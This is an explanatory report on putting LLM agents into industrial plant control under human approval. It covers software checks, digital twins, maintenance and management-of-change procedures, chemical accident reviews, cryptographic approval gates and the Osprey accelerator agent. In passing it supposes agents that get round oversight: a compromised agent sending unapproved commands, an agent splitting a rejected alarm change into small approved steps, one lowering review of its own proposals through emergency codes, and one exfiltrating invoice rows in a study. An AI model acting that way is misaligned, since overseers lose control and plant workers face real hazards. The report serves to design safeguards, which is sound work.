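| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
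|---|---|---|
| Mixing: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing: failed pump, clogging, leak | 10 of 10 each | 10 of 10 each |
| Reactor: fouled heat exchange | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened outlet pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Mean time per run, mixing | 33 seconds | 41 seconds |
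| Mean time per run, reactor | 52 seconds | 43 seconds |

The paper reports 60 mixing runs per model, 10 more than these five faults account for. In the reactor, a run counted as a success only if a proposal passed validation within five reprompts. Runs that ended with a preprogrammed fallback counted as failures, even if the reactor kept operating.

The stuck cooling valve is the fault most like the invented reactor's problem. For this fault, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two reprompts on average to find workable setpoints, while GPT-4o-mini never recovered after its first proposal failed. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback corrects occasional slips but cannot compensate for a model that can't identify the faulty component. Their setup made this easier for the agents because the monitoring software identified the fault for them.

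The delays would matter little for recommendation (a). If the reactor warms by half a degree a minute, it gains less than half a degree in 52 seconds, and a reviewer will need longer than that to read the recommendation. Delays matter more when the plant changes quickly relative to the model's response time. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* includes a second experiment on real laboratory equipment, in which the model had to keep the average temperature of two small heaters at a target while a fan cooled one of them.

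Each decision on the hardware took 34 seconds on average and up to 73, compared with an average of 12 seconds in a simulation that paused while the model worked. The heaters kept running under the previous command during each decision, so the readings no longer matched what the model expected, and the model needed more reprompts. A conventional controller also did better than every LLM. In the simulation, its average temperature error was about a third of the error for GPT-3.5, the best LLM.

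The same experiment shows why the simulation shouldn't be left to the LLM. The LLM's predictions of a heater's temperature were 0.1 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after 30. In one worked answer, it left out heat loss to the surroundings.

OperAItor compares different kinds of check on the same 20 fault scenarios. Vyas and Mercangöz tested GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B under five arrangements: no check beyond whether the plant could execute the command, a second call to the same LLM as judge, a digital twin, ADMIT tiers T0 to T3, and ADMIT tiers T0 to T4. For every model except Llama 3.2 3B, the arrangements with further checks recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of the $399,000 lost without an agent.

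Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model, had 13 plant stops with no further check, 7 with the rule-based checks, and 15 with an LLM judge that used the same model. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that two calls to the same model may make the same mistakes. A judge can also do harm by rejecting a good action while the fault develops.

The T4 tier in OperAItor simulates 30 minutes with the action and 30 minutes without it, then compares the safety margins. For an upper limit, the margin is the distance from the projected value to the limit, divided by the distance from the normal value to the limit, so it is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. In the invented reactor, suppose the temperature would peak at 105 °C with no action and at 100 °C with the 8% feed cut. The margins are (110 − 105) / 20 = 0.25 and (110 − 100) / 20 = 0.5, so the cut increases the margin. If the 8% feed increase that passed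 the range check in the previous section brought the peak to 108 °C, the margin would be 0.1, and a strict enough T4 would reject it.

These simulations had advantages that a real plant would not have. OperAItor's twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its hidden state, and the plant's clock stopped while the agent decided. The results are therefore a favourable estimate of what twin checks could achieve and don't show whether an answer would have arrived in time.

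### Keeping the LLM out of the decision

*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) separates the LLM from the checks more strictly. Its Autonomous Action Execution framework has four layers and confines the LLM to a Monitor layer that can only observe. The LLM interprets plant data and proposes actions, while conventional software with fixed rules verifies and executes them. A verified action can go ahead without a reviewer, so an advisory-only plant would have to replace the execution stage with an approval gate.

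Verification relies on the piping and instrumentation diagram, the engineering drawing that shows how vessels, pipes, valves and instruments connect. The software treats the drawing as a network and follows its connections. It checks that the equipment named in a proposal exists, that it can be actuated, and that the action is consistent with the position the equipment takes on failure. It also checks what the change would affect downstream. An instruction to open a temperature sensor or a valve the model had invented would fail these checks. Each scenario also has a list of forbidden actions.

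Schall tested the framework on five synthetic scenarios. Three came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a research benchmark since 1993, and the other two involved a polymer reactor and a dryer. In one test, he wrote 43 proposals, some with deliberate errors, and the software caught every error it was designed to cover. In another test of 50 runs, LLMs made unsafe proposals in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the conditions. The software again caught every invalid proposal in the categories it covered.

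The perfect recall score applies only to structural errors and listed forbidden actions. It doesn't measure how the software handles unlisted types of error or how many good proposals the checks reject. Still, the 70% figure is a strong argument for such checks, because without them a reviewer would spend most of the day rejecting proposals that a program could have stopped.

### What a passed check can miss

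All these checks depend on rules that people wrote, and the rules can be wrong or out of date. Suppose the invented plant replaced its feed pump last year and the new pump overheats below 9.5 tonnes per hour, but the profile still lists the old minimum of 7. Recommendation (a), for 9.2 tonnes per hour, would pass every tier each time it was checked, because a fixed rule repeats its errors. Misra and colleagues therefore ask for human review of profiles and a traceable source for each rule, which would at least let an engineer find the outdated limit.

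Keeping the rules correct takes a lot of work. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues say that collecting plant knowledge is the main cost of deployment, and that people still have to review safety-critical information that software extracts from engineering documents. *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) proposes using an LLM only for this preparatory work. Before a numerical controller is trained, the LLM turns plant documents into cards that list which measurement an action affects, in which direction and after what delay. Engineers can inspect the cards and remove wrong ones, and the LLM takes no part in live decisions. The proposal is still a hypothesis, and a card can be wrong even after inspection.

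A check can also rely on wrong information about the plant. T1 can reject an old reading, but a recent reading from a faulty sensor looks valid. If the twin and the agent both rely on the equipment record, an unrecorded pump switch would mislead both, so their agreement would add little assurance. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge in *From Detection to Action* that a twin can test an action only against faults that someone has modelled. If nobody has modelled a partial blockage in a cooling pipe, for example, the simulation will run as if the pipe were clear.

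The verdict also applies only to the period that was checked. A 30-minute simulation of the feed cut cannot show whether the bearing will last until day 3. The plant may change between the check and the approval, so software has to recheck the important conditions when someone carries out the action.

Reviewers may forget these limits when the screen shows only a green "passed", since people tend to scrutinize advice less when something else has checked it. The screen could instead list what the verdict covers. For recommendation (a), it might read: "Flow reading 2 minutes old. Simulated for 30 minutes. Minimum feed last reviewed 14 months ago. Standby pump not tested." An operator who sees that list knows to ask about the new feed pump and to have someone run the standby pump.

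## Sending recommendations through existing approval and scheduling procedures

After a recommendation passes its software checks, someone with the authority to act on it must decide whether to do so. Operators already change setpoints, planners release repairs and engineers review new alarm limits under procedures that specify who may approve each action. An advisory-only agent can send its recommendations through the same procedures. CISA also describes this arrangement.

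These procedures differ greatly in speed and thoroughness. In the invented plant, the feed cut (a) goes to the control-room operator, the earlier bearing replacement (b) to the maintenance department, and the higher alarm limit (c) to MOC.

### Setpoint changes by the operator

A control-room operator can usually change a setpoint without asking anyone, as long as the new value stays within limits the plant has already approved. In the United States, the federal safety rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119, eCFR) requires many hazardous plants to record safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow. Their operating procedures must explain what happens outside the limits and how to correct it. According to guidance in an appendix to the rule, operators need flexibility within the limits, but any operation outside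 them needs approval through management of change (MOC).

Recommendation (a) would lower the feed from 10 to 9.2 tonnes per hour, well inside the invented plant's range of 7 to 11. The operator checks whether the cooling is weakening, whether the equipment downstream can run on less feed, and whether starting the standby pump would be better. These checks take a few minutes, and the only record may be her entry in the shift log. If the agent had recommended 6.5 tonnes per hour, which is below that range, she could not have approved it alone. She could still shut the reactor down in an emergency, because the rule requires plants to assign that responsibility to qualified operators.

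### Production scheduling

The operator can cut the feed, but a production scheduler usually decides how long the plant can run at a lower rate. The scheduler sets what the plant makes and when, based on customer orders, stocks, raw materials and available equipment. Schedules typically cover days or weeks, so a recommendation held until the next revision may be delayed that long.

An 8% cut removes 0.8 tonnes of feed per hour, or about 19 tonnes a day. Product in storage might cover the loss for a day or two. The total would reach about 400 tonnes if the cut lasted until the original repair date on day 21, but only about 58 tonnes if the repair were done on day 3. The scheduler therefore has a good reason to support recommendation (b), and may know of a day when the plant needs little output and can most easily spare a pump.

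The scheduler's agreement is a commercial check, not a safety review. The scheduler can even work against safety by asking for full feed because of a late order while the bearing is still failing. A lasting change of rate may also need a technical review under MOC, which covers changes in process technology. The appendix to the US rule lists changes in production rates as a possible cause of such changes.

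### The maintenance path

Most maintenance work passes through a work order system. GlobalSpec's *Maintenance Planning and Scheduling Handbook, Second Edition* describes it as the process through which a maintenance department manages all its work. Job titles vary between plants, but a typical sequence for the bearing replacement looks like this:

| Stage | Who usually decides | What they check |
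|---|---|---|
| Notification | Operator or technician | Which pump has a problem, and what it is |
| Screening | Supervisor | Whether the job is necessary, new and urgent |
| Planning | Maintenance planner | Spare bearing, tools, skills, hours and job steps |
| Scheduling | Maintenance and production schedulers | A day when both the crew and the pump are free |
| Isolation and permit | Authorised permit issuer | Motor locked off, valves closed, casing drained |
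| Close-out | Crew and operators | Pump runs properly; crew has recorded what it found |

Maintenance departments use urgency codes to control how soon work is done. IDCON's *A Helpful Guide for Using CMMS Codes in Maintenance* lists typical codes for work required immediately or within one week, two weeks, one month or three months. These are targets, so jobs may take longer. Moving the bearing replacement from day 21 to day 3 changes its code from "within one month" to "within one week".

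Because the work order already exists, recommendation (b) enters this sequence at the scheduling stage. A supervisor screened the job earlier and decided that day 21 was soon enough. The schedulers can find a crew for day 3, but they may not know why the supervisor chose the later date or whether the vibration has changed since, so somebody should repeat the screening with the new readings.

The law may also restrict the choice of date. If the vibration is outside the plant's acceptable limits, the US rule requires the employer either to correct the fault before using the pump further or to correct it in a safe and timely manner while taking the steps needed for safe operation. The feed cut might be one of those steps.

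Emergency codes shorten the review. Plant Services' *Build a workflow process that helps you better manage your maintenance team* recommends that emergency work go directly to execution, with a work order mainly to document it, but that urgent work should not simply bypass planning. In the cooling pump case, the planner noticed that nobody had run the standby pump for five months, and an emergency code would have sent the job to execution without her review. An agent that can propose the code can therefore propose how much review its own recommendation gets. A plant can avoid this by allowing only people to assign the emergency code.

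The crew needs a permit to work before opening the pump. *Safe maintenance permits to work in isolation*, from Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, HSENI, calls for several signatures. An authorised person signs to confirm that the precautions are in place, and a competent person accepts the permit for the crew, confirming that they understand the work and its hazards. If the job runs into another shift, further signatures confirm that the plant is still safe to work on. The permit is signed again when the crew hands the equipment back. Hydro Tasmania's *Permit to Work (PTW) procedure* (2026), from an Australian electricity company, also has separate stages for planning, approval, restoration and review.

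*Why are permit to work systems important?*, from the British safety regulator HSE, warns that issuing a permit does not by itself make a job safe. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* lists wrong information about the work among the hazards. If an agent relies on an outdated equipment record and names the wrong pump, someone may copy the error from the work order to the permit. The crew could then isolate the healthy pump and leave the reactor running on the worn one.

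### Management of change

The US rule requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. It exempts a "replacement in kind", defined as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A new bearing that meets the pump's specification is exempt, so recommendation (b) normally needs only a work order and a permit. If the store has only a bearing with a lower temperature rating, fitting it may count as a change, and the job is unlikely to be ready by day 3.

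People can easily overlook this distinction. *Replacement in Kind* (2020), a guideline from the insurer AXA XL, calls recognising a change one of the more basic problems in managing it. Somebody at the invented plant treated the new feed pump as a replacement in kind, although it overheats at feed rates the design allows. As a result, no MOC review took place and the old minimum stayed in the plant's records. The operator who approves recommendation (a) is acting within her authority but may damage the pump. An agent could cause a similar error by describing a spare part as "equivalent" when nobody has compared the specifications.

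Recommendation (c) needs MOC, because the appendix to the rule lists changes in alarms and interlocks among equipment changes. Before any change, the review must address five matters. An agent could write something plausible for each:

| Matter to address | What the agent might write | What somebody has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | "The alarm sounds repeatedly without a process upset." | Did the alarms begin when the pump vibration rose? |
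| Effect on safety and health | "The SIS limit is unchanged." | Can the operator still respond with six minutes less? |
| Operating procedures | "No revision needed." | Do any alarm instructions give the old limit? |
| Time period | "Until the bearing is replaced." | Who will restore the limit, and when? |
| Authorisation | "Process engineer." | Does the hazard call for other departments too? |

Each employer decides who must sign. The appendix suggests that a checklist reviewed by one authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a hazard evaluation and approval by operations, maintenance and safety. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, advises companies to match the level of authorisation to the risk. The size of a change to an alarm limit is a poor guide to its risk. Raising the limit by 3 °C, for example, gives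 the operator six minutes less to respond.

The same requirements apply to temporary changes. According to the appendix, temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and plants need to set and monitor time limits so that these changes don't become permanent. The plant must also inform and train the affected operators and maintenance workers before it starts up the changed part of the process.

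The rule sets no deadline for completing an MOC review. In an accident case documented in CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), the company approved the review 35 days after opening it. This is only one case, and the reviewers had little reason to hurry because the plant was already operating with the change.

### What the delay costs and what it buys

With some illustrative times, the three recommendations compare as follows:

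| Recommendation | Route | Signatures | Time until action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Cut feed by 8% | Operator's setpoint change | 1: operator's log entry | 5 minutes |
| (b) Replace bearing on day 3 | Work order and permit | 5: planner, production scheduler, permit issue, acceptance, hand-back | 3 days |
| (c) Raise alarm limit by 3 °C | MOC | 4: process engineer, operations, maintenance, safety | 14 days |

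Recommendation (a) would be useless if it had to follow either of the slower routes. If the cooling fails and the temperature rises by half a degree a minute, the reactor goes from its normal 90 °C to the SIS limit of 110 °C in 40 minutes. Even without an emergency, the recommendation goes out of date. If the plant approved it through MOC on day 14, the crew would already have replaced the bearing on day 3, and the plant would then lose 19 tonnes of feed a day to protect against a fault that no longer existed.

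For (c), the delay is an advantage. If the alarms stop after the bearing replacement, the failing pump was probably causing them, and the engineers can withdraw the request. If they continue, the case for a new limit is stronger than on day 0. If an agent could get the limit changed within an hour, the reviewers would have to decide without this evidence.

Existing procedures also bring in people with information the agent lacks. In TechTarget's *Agentic industrial AI and the indispensable connected worker*, Sundeep Ravande says that operators, maintenance crews, stores staff and safety officers must coordinate when equipment in a large chemical plant behaves abnormally. Ravande is chief executive of Innovapptive, which sells software for this work, so he has an interest in stressing the need for it. But the bearing job does depend on all four groups, and the work order already connects them.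 Each can object before the crew opens the pump, and if something goes wrong, the record shows who approved each step.

A new approval screen built for the agent would have none of this at first. Reusing the existing procedures seems better for most recommendations, provided that people actually carry out the checks.

### Accidents after incomplete or missing reviews

Reviewers sometimes complete the paperwork for a change without finding the hazard it creates. In June 2013, a heat exchanger exploded at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, killing two workers. Another 167 people reported injuries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board traced the explosion to a change made 12 years earlier.

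The exchanger was one of two reboilers, which supply heat to a distillation column. Originally both ran together, and a relief valve at the top of the column protected them from excess pressure. In 2001, Williams installed valves that let workers clean one reboiler while the other kept running. Closing these valves also cut off the idle reboiler from the relief valve. Hot water flowing through its tubes could then heat trapped liquid propane until the shell burst.

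The company's MOC procedure required six departments to assess the safety of the change using checklist questions, and none identified the hazard. The reviewers recorded that the valves did not have to be locked open, that the existing operating procedures were adequate, and that the change needed no formal hazard analysis. But the only startup procedure was a generic one last revised in 1996, which assumed the opposite arrangement of fluids inside the reboiler. CSB concluded that the reviewers had focused on documents and maintenance for the new valves and paid too little attention to how the valves would affect the process.

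They were also too late to prevent the change. Workers installed the valves while the plant was shut down from 4 January to 20 February 2001. Williams opened the MOC review on 2 March, after restarting the plant, and approved it on 6 April. A separate pre-startup safety review on 1 February used a form with 21 questions. Managers approved the form even though the reviewers had left several important questions blank, including one on whether the relief valves were ready for use.

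Later reviewers came closer to finding the problem. In 2006, a hazard analysis team recognised that the reboilers might lack pressure protection and recommended locking open at least one valve on each. The company's tracking system listed this action as complete in January 2010, but workers had locked open a valve only on the reboiler in use. A 2011 team relied on the tracking system and recorded both reboilers as protected without checking the equipment. In May 2012, an employee updating the drawing wrote in an email that only the reboiler in service was to have a locked valve. The drawing was updated to show this, but the action tracker was not, and nobody corrected the valves.

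On the morning of the accident, the flow of hot water through the operating reboiler was falling. An operations supervisor tried to discuss switching reboilers with his manager, but the manager was unavailable, and the supervisor went back to the equipment. The CSB found that he had probably opened the hot-water valves on the idle reboiler, which exploded about three minutes later. The company had no hazard analysis or specific procedure for this work. Years of formal reviews had left the hazard in place, and an action within an experienced person's normal duties was enough to release it.

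Extra signatures add little protection if reviewers rely on one another. Suppose six reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing a hazard. If they work independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If five of them assume the first has checked and don't check for themselves, the chance of missing it is 70%.

In other accidents, no one reviews the work because no one recognises the need to. Occupational Health & Safety's *New CSB Bulletin Hits the Basics of Safety* (2017) describes a 2016 refinery fire that severely burned four workers. During maintenance, operators removed bolts that held a pressure-containing part on a valve. When they tried to open the valve, it came apart and released flammable vapour, which ignited. CSB found that the workers had followed accepted practices that nobody had adequately analysed for hazards.

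CSB's *Management of Change*, a bulletin on two accidents in 1998, recommends applying MOC to unexpected departures from normal operation as well as to planned changes. In one of the accidents, a plant lost its steam supply, and tarry oil began to solidify in the pipework. After the steam returned, operators could not inject it by the normal route and had to improvise, although no one had proposed a change to the plant.

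These investigations show how reviews fail but not how often, because CSB investigates accidents and its reports leave out the reviews that prevented accidents. For permits, Riley (1995) cites British figures from a 1987 report in which 30% of reported chemical industry incidents involved maintenance, and inadequate or missing permit systems played a part in 20% of those. That is 6% of all the reported incidents, but it is only a rough indication, since the figure is nearly forty years old and doesn't separate inadequate permit systems from missing ones.

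### When an agent writes the request

An agent can make these weaknesses worse. A technician who fills in a change request has usually seen the equipment, and the effort of completing the form discourages weak requests. An agent can complete the five MOC entries for the alarm limit in seconds, even if no one has compared the alarm times with the pump's vibration. The text may be clearer and more thorough than what most technicians would write, so a reviewer may wrongly assume that someone investigated. A plant can restore part of the lost check by requiring a named person to investigate and submit each request.

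Later signatories may also misunderstand what the earlier ones did. A safety officer who sees the process engineer's signature on (c) may assume that the engineer studied the alarm history, but the engineer may have relied instead on the agent's summary and a "passed" result from the software checks. In that case, both people have signed the form without either of them looking at the original data.

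Agents can generate requests faster than people can review them. HSE already warns about too many permits arriving at the start of a shift and suggests spreading the work out or providing more authorisers. *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety* (Shah, 2026) likewise advises companies to give human reviewers manageable workloads and the evidence behind an agent's findings.

Related recommendations can also cause problems when they go to different people. The operator sees the feed cut, the planner sees the bearing job, and the MOC reviewers see the alarm limit. In the MOC request, the alarm looks like a nuisance. The reviewers may not know that the same agent has just diagnosed a failing cooling pump, which is the best reason to reject the request. Shah notes that agents can link reports, inspections and change requests to find patterns that people might miss. An agent used this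 way could attach the pump diagnosis and the open work order to the MOC form, so the reviewers would see the likely cause of the alarms.

Introducing the agent may need a review. Shah recommends treating the deployment of AI as a change, with a hazard assessment and consultation with workers before and after launch. The US rule may not require such a review for every effect of the agent, particularly effects on staffing. After the 2005 explosions at BP's Texas City refinery, CSB asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the rule, to require MOC for organisational changes such as lower staffing levels. CSB (2013) rated OSHA's response unacceptable. As of August 2026, the MOC paragraph still didn't mention organisational changes. A plant that cut its planning team because an agent now prepared the work orders might have no explicit duty under that paragraph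 to review the cut.

The agent can also become less reliable when the plant changes. CISA warns that changes to a production process can affect an AI model's performance. A plant can add a line to its MOC form requiring someone to notify the person who maintains the agent's plant information. If the new feed pump had gone through MOC, that person could have corrected the minimum feed rate, and the software checks would have rejected the 8% cut.

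## Tying an approval to the action carried out

An operator who approves the 8% feed cut agrees to one setpoint change under the conditions she can see at that moment. Her approval doesn't cover a different value, a second cut or the same cut tomorrow. If she enters the new setpoint herself, she applies these limits without thinking about them. If software makes the change, or another person does the job days later, engineers have to build the limits into the procedure.

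### The sequence from approval to result

Suppose the invented plant lets software carry out the feed cut once an operator approves it. The software first freezes the recommendation by saving the action record where the agent can't edit it. The frozen record should give absolute values, such as "lower the feed setpoint from 10.0 to 9.2 tonnes per hour", so that the software can't add its cut to one an operator has already made. The software also computes a hash, a short code derived from everything in the record. Changing 9.2 to 9.3 gives a different hash, so another program can later use the hash to check whether it received the record the operator approved.

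The operator's screen then shows the values in the frozen record and the expected effects: a simulated peak of 100 °C instead of 105 °C, and about 19 tonnes less feed a day. The screen should take these figures directly from the record and the simulation. If the agent writes the description instead, the operator may approve a sentence that doesn't match the record.

When she approves, the software stores her name, the time and the hash. It then issues a digital permission, which a gateway in front of the control system requires before forwarding a change. In *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer infrastructure, each permission covers one action, target and set of parameters. Checking who sent a request isn't enough, because a compromised agent can send an unapproved command from a valid account.

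An authorisation should work only once. If two agent tasks present the same authorisation at the same moment, two checks can both accept it, and the action runs twice. The gateway in *KedgeFlow* prevents this by recording the use in a shared register, in a single step that a second request cannot interrupt. A replacement authorisation shares the original's single use, so only one of them can be used.

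An expiry time limits how long an unused approval remains valid. Approval for the feed cut might expire after 10 minutes because it depends on a current flow reading, while approval for the bearing job could last until the end of day 3. But an expiry time doesn't help if a pump trips one minute after the approval, so the gateway also has to recheck the plant immediately before it acts.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026), a framework for controlling the financial risk of agents' actions, gives each authorisation an expiry time and a hash of the information behind the decision. If that information has changed, the software can't use the authorisation and must have the action evaluated again, fall back to a safe default or escalate. Requiring an exact match would be too strict for a reactor, where the temperature reading may change every few seconds. Engineers would need conditions with tolerances,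 such as "feed setpoint still 10.0, cooling flow within 5% of the value shown, reactor below 95 °C". The expiry time would still be useful because nobody can list every condition that matters.

Some actions take long enough for conditions to change while they are under way. In a simulation in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026), an excavator still dumps its load after the operator has closed the dumping site. The proposed design adds a monitor that checks permission during the movement and can stop it. A plant could do the same for a gradual feed reduction. Stopping a pump changeover halfway is more dangerous because it could leave neither pump running. Engineers therefore have to decide beforehand at which points the software may stop it.

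After acting, the software has to check what happened. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, describe practice at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois. They warn that an unanswered request may still have been accepted. If the connection drops after the gateway sends the feed cut, the gateway should read the setpoint before trying again. Repeating "set to 9.2" would do no harm, but repeating "add 50 kg of catalyst" would double the amount added.

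Du and colleagues also point out that a completed command doesn't prove that the problem is solved. A setpoint of 9.2 shows only that the controller accepted the change. The flow meter has to show that the feed fell, and the temperature trend has to show whether the cut helped.

If the result is wrong, the software may be able to reverse the action. But reversing the feed cut means raising the feed, which would be dangerous if the cooling had weakened further. When approving the cut, the operator could also approve the conditions for reversing it, for example "restore 10.0 only if cooling flow is normal". Other actions cannot be reversed; once a crew has removed a bearing, for example, it can only finish the job.

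### A standby pump fails after approval

The bearing replacement, recommendation (b), leaves more time for conditions to change. On day 0, the planner has the standby pump tested, finds that it works and approves the replacement for day 3. On day 2, the standby pump's shaft seal begins to leak, so the operators take the pump out of service and open a separate work order for the seal. The bearing job remains approved, with the same date, parts and crew. If the crew goes ahead, the reactor will have no working cooling pump.

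The planner made no mistake on day 0, but her decision depended on the standby pump. The approved action mentions only the duty pump, so comparing hashes would not reveal the problem. She needs to attach the condition "standby pump in service and run under load within the last 24 hours" to the work order. The maintenance system can check it when releasing the job, and the permit issuer can check it again. The control room should make the final check just before stopping the duty pump, because cancelling the job up to that point wastes little more than the crew's time.

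If the condition fails, the software should suspend the job and alert the planner. It shouldn't pick a new date itself, because the planner now faces a different decision with the duty pump still wearing out and no backup. If the seal repair takes two days, postponing the bearing job to day 5 means running the worn pump for two more days. If the feed cut stays in place, the plant also gives up another 38 tonnes of feed. The planner and operators might accept that or shut the reactor down.

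Starting the standby pump and measuring its flow takes longer than reading the equipment record, but it would reveal a leak that nobody has recorded.

Approvals given further ahead of the action need more rechecking. Suppose the standby pump has a 1% chance of going out of service on any given day. The chance of this happening within 3 days of the approval is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Over 21 days, it rises to about 19%.

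### The action carried out differs from the one displayed

An approved action can also change before it reaches the equipment. This happens most easily if the operator approves a description and the model writes the actual command afterwards, since that command may contain a different value. Names can cause the same problem. If the approved record identifies a faulty pump only as the "duty cooling pump" and the operators then switch to a healthy one, software that looks up the name will find the healthy pump. Recording the pump's equipment number avoids this.

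Limit checks may not detect that an approved action has been replaced. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* warns that another valid motion can take the place of the approved one. In the invented plant, a cut to 8.5 tonnes per hour is within the permitted range, so only a comparison with the frozen record would show that the operator agreed to 9.2. Work orders need similar protection. If someone adds a coupling replacement to the approved bearing job, the maintenance system should cancel the approval and send the job back to the planner.

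The comparison works only if every command to the equipment goes through it. Du and colleagues describe a program at the Advanced Photon Source that lets agents set a device or run a procedure immediately. Its developers deliberately left out an approval step because they expect the agent software to provide one. If that software has none, agents can move equipment without review.

### Osprey at the Advanced Light Source

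Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses the Osprey framework in the control room of the Advanced Light Source (ALS), a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. The agent there can write to the control system, so it is not advisory-only.

Many agents choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one, so an operator cannot review the whole task in advance. In *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025), the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, including which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. With plan review turned on, the software then pauses so the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps. It can also pause before running code the model has written. At each pause, it saves the program's full state so work can resume from the same point.

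At ALS, every step that controls the machine needs explicit human approval. Caution is needed because losing the beam typically interrupts dozens of experiments at once for at least 30 minutes, and can interrupt them for several hours (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*).

The example involves insertion devices, magnets whose adjustable gap affects the beam. A user asked the agent to find the widest and narrowest gaps of the past three days, then move each device from one to the other and back while measuring the beam size. The request specified 30 points across the range, a 5-second wait after each move and five measurements at each point. The agent wrote separate programs to find the gap range, to move the devices and take measurements, and to plot the results, and only the second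 needed write access.

With 30 points in each direction, that program moves each device about 60 times. The operator appears to approve the program as a whole rather than each move. This is practical for a measurement that takes about an hour, but she has to work out from the code what it will do. Osprey also lets a facility set limits for each control channel, which can stop an out-of-range value that she overlooks.

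The saved state covers the program but not the accelerator. If a plan waits overnight for approval, the software can resume exactly where it stopped, but the accelerator may be running under different conditions by then. The *Osprey* paper describes neither an expiry time for waiting plans nor a fresh check of the accelerator when work resumes, so a facility would have to add both.

Operators can type short commands to change some approval settings while the system is running. One command turns on plan review, and another makes approval selective. This saves time during analyses that only read data. Hellert and colleagues don't specify who may use these commands or whether they can also relax approval for hardware writes. A plant with a similar system should enforce approval for writes outside the agent software and log every settings change under a person's name.

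Both papers present the same experiment at ALS, which gave the expected physical result. Hellert and colleagues report that preparation took a few minutes instead of the several hours manual programming typically requires. Neither paper reports how many plans operators edited or rejected, or how many errors they missed. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can plan, wait for approval and act in a working control room, but it does not measure how well operators review the plans.

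Several accelerators were using Osprey by September 2026, according to Du and colleagues. At the Advanced Photon Source, Osprey mostly reads data, and it may write only to approved channels and within each channel's limits. For one beam measurement, the agent chooses the settings for an existing routine instead of writing a program. This should be easier to review than the ALS program, because engineers have already validated the routine and the operator only has to judge the settings.

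### An approval gate for industrial machines

Graul, Żarski and Mikołajewski, in *Applied Sciences*, propose a design based on industrial standards. The agent looks up technical values, such as a motor's rated speed, in the Asset Administration Shell (AAS), a standardised digital description of a piece of equipment. This makes the agent less likely to invent them. The AAS needs protection too, since a wrong value in it would mislead the agent. *Milestone for industrial digitalisation*, from IDTA, the association that publishes the AAS standard, announces detailed controls on who may access these descriptions.

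The agent acts by calling OPC UA methods, which are named functions that a machine makes available to other software. A method might start a motor or set its speed, within safety boundaries that the PLC validates. A cryptographic approval gate blocks every physical action that lacks a documented human authorisation.

This design gives the agent less freedom than the ALS system does. At ALS, the model wrote new code for an experiment too unusual to justify a dedicated program. An agent restricted to OPC UA methods can only use functions that engineers have already written, so it would be less useful for such a task, but the reviewer only has to check a function name and a few values.

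A cryptographic signature can prove that a record was approved with a particular person's key and has not been altered since. It does not show whether the person read the record before approving it. The signature must also cover the complete action, including its target and values, because otherwise a signed "yes" could be attached to a different command.

Graul and colleagues tested the design in two laboratory cases. The maintenance case took 14.9 seconds including human approval, with 1.7 seconds for software processing. The scheduling case took 62 seconds, with about 15 for processing. Experts estimated that, by hand, the maintenance work would take about 8 minutes and the scheduling work 25 to 40 minutes. However, each case was a single scripted run with one human response, so the times show only that the design can work. The operator in the maintenance case had at most about 13 seconds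 to decide, which may be enough to read a short request but not to test a standby pump.

They justify mandatory approval partly with an industrial survey of 117 people, in which 47% of employees said human oversight is irreplaceable. That figure measures employees' opinion of oversight, not how many errors oversight catches.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Tying each approval to one action doesn't help if every action is acceptable but the combination is not. Suppose the invented plant rejects recommendation (c), the 3 °C increase in the alarm limit, but lets a process engineer approve changes of up to 1 °C with a short checklist. Over three weeks, the agent submits three requests for 1 °C each. The engineer approves each one, as he is authorized to, and the software makes exactly those changes. The limit is now 3 °C higher, and the operator has lost the same six minutes of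 response time.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with office tasks. In its main example, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer has no reason to refuse based on the request alone.

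The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
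| Exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and a log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

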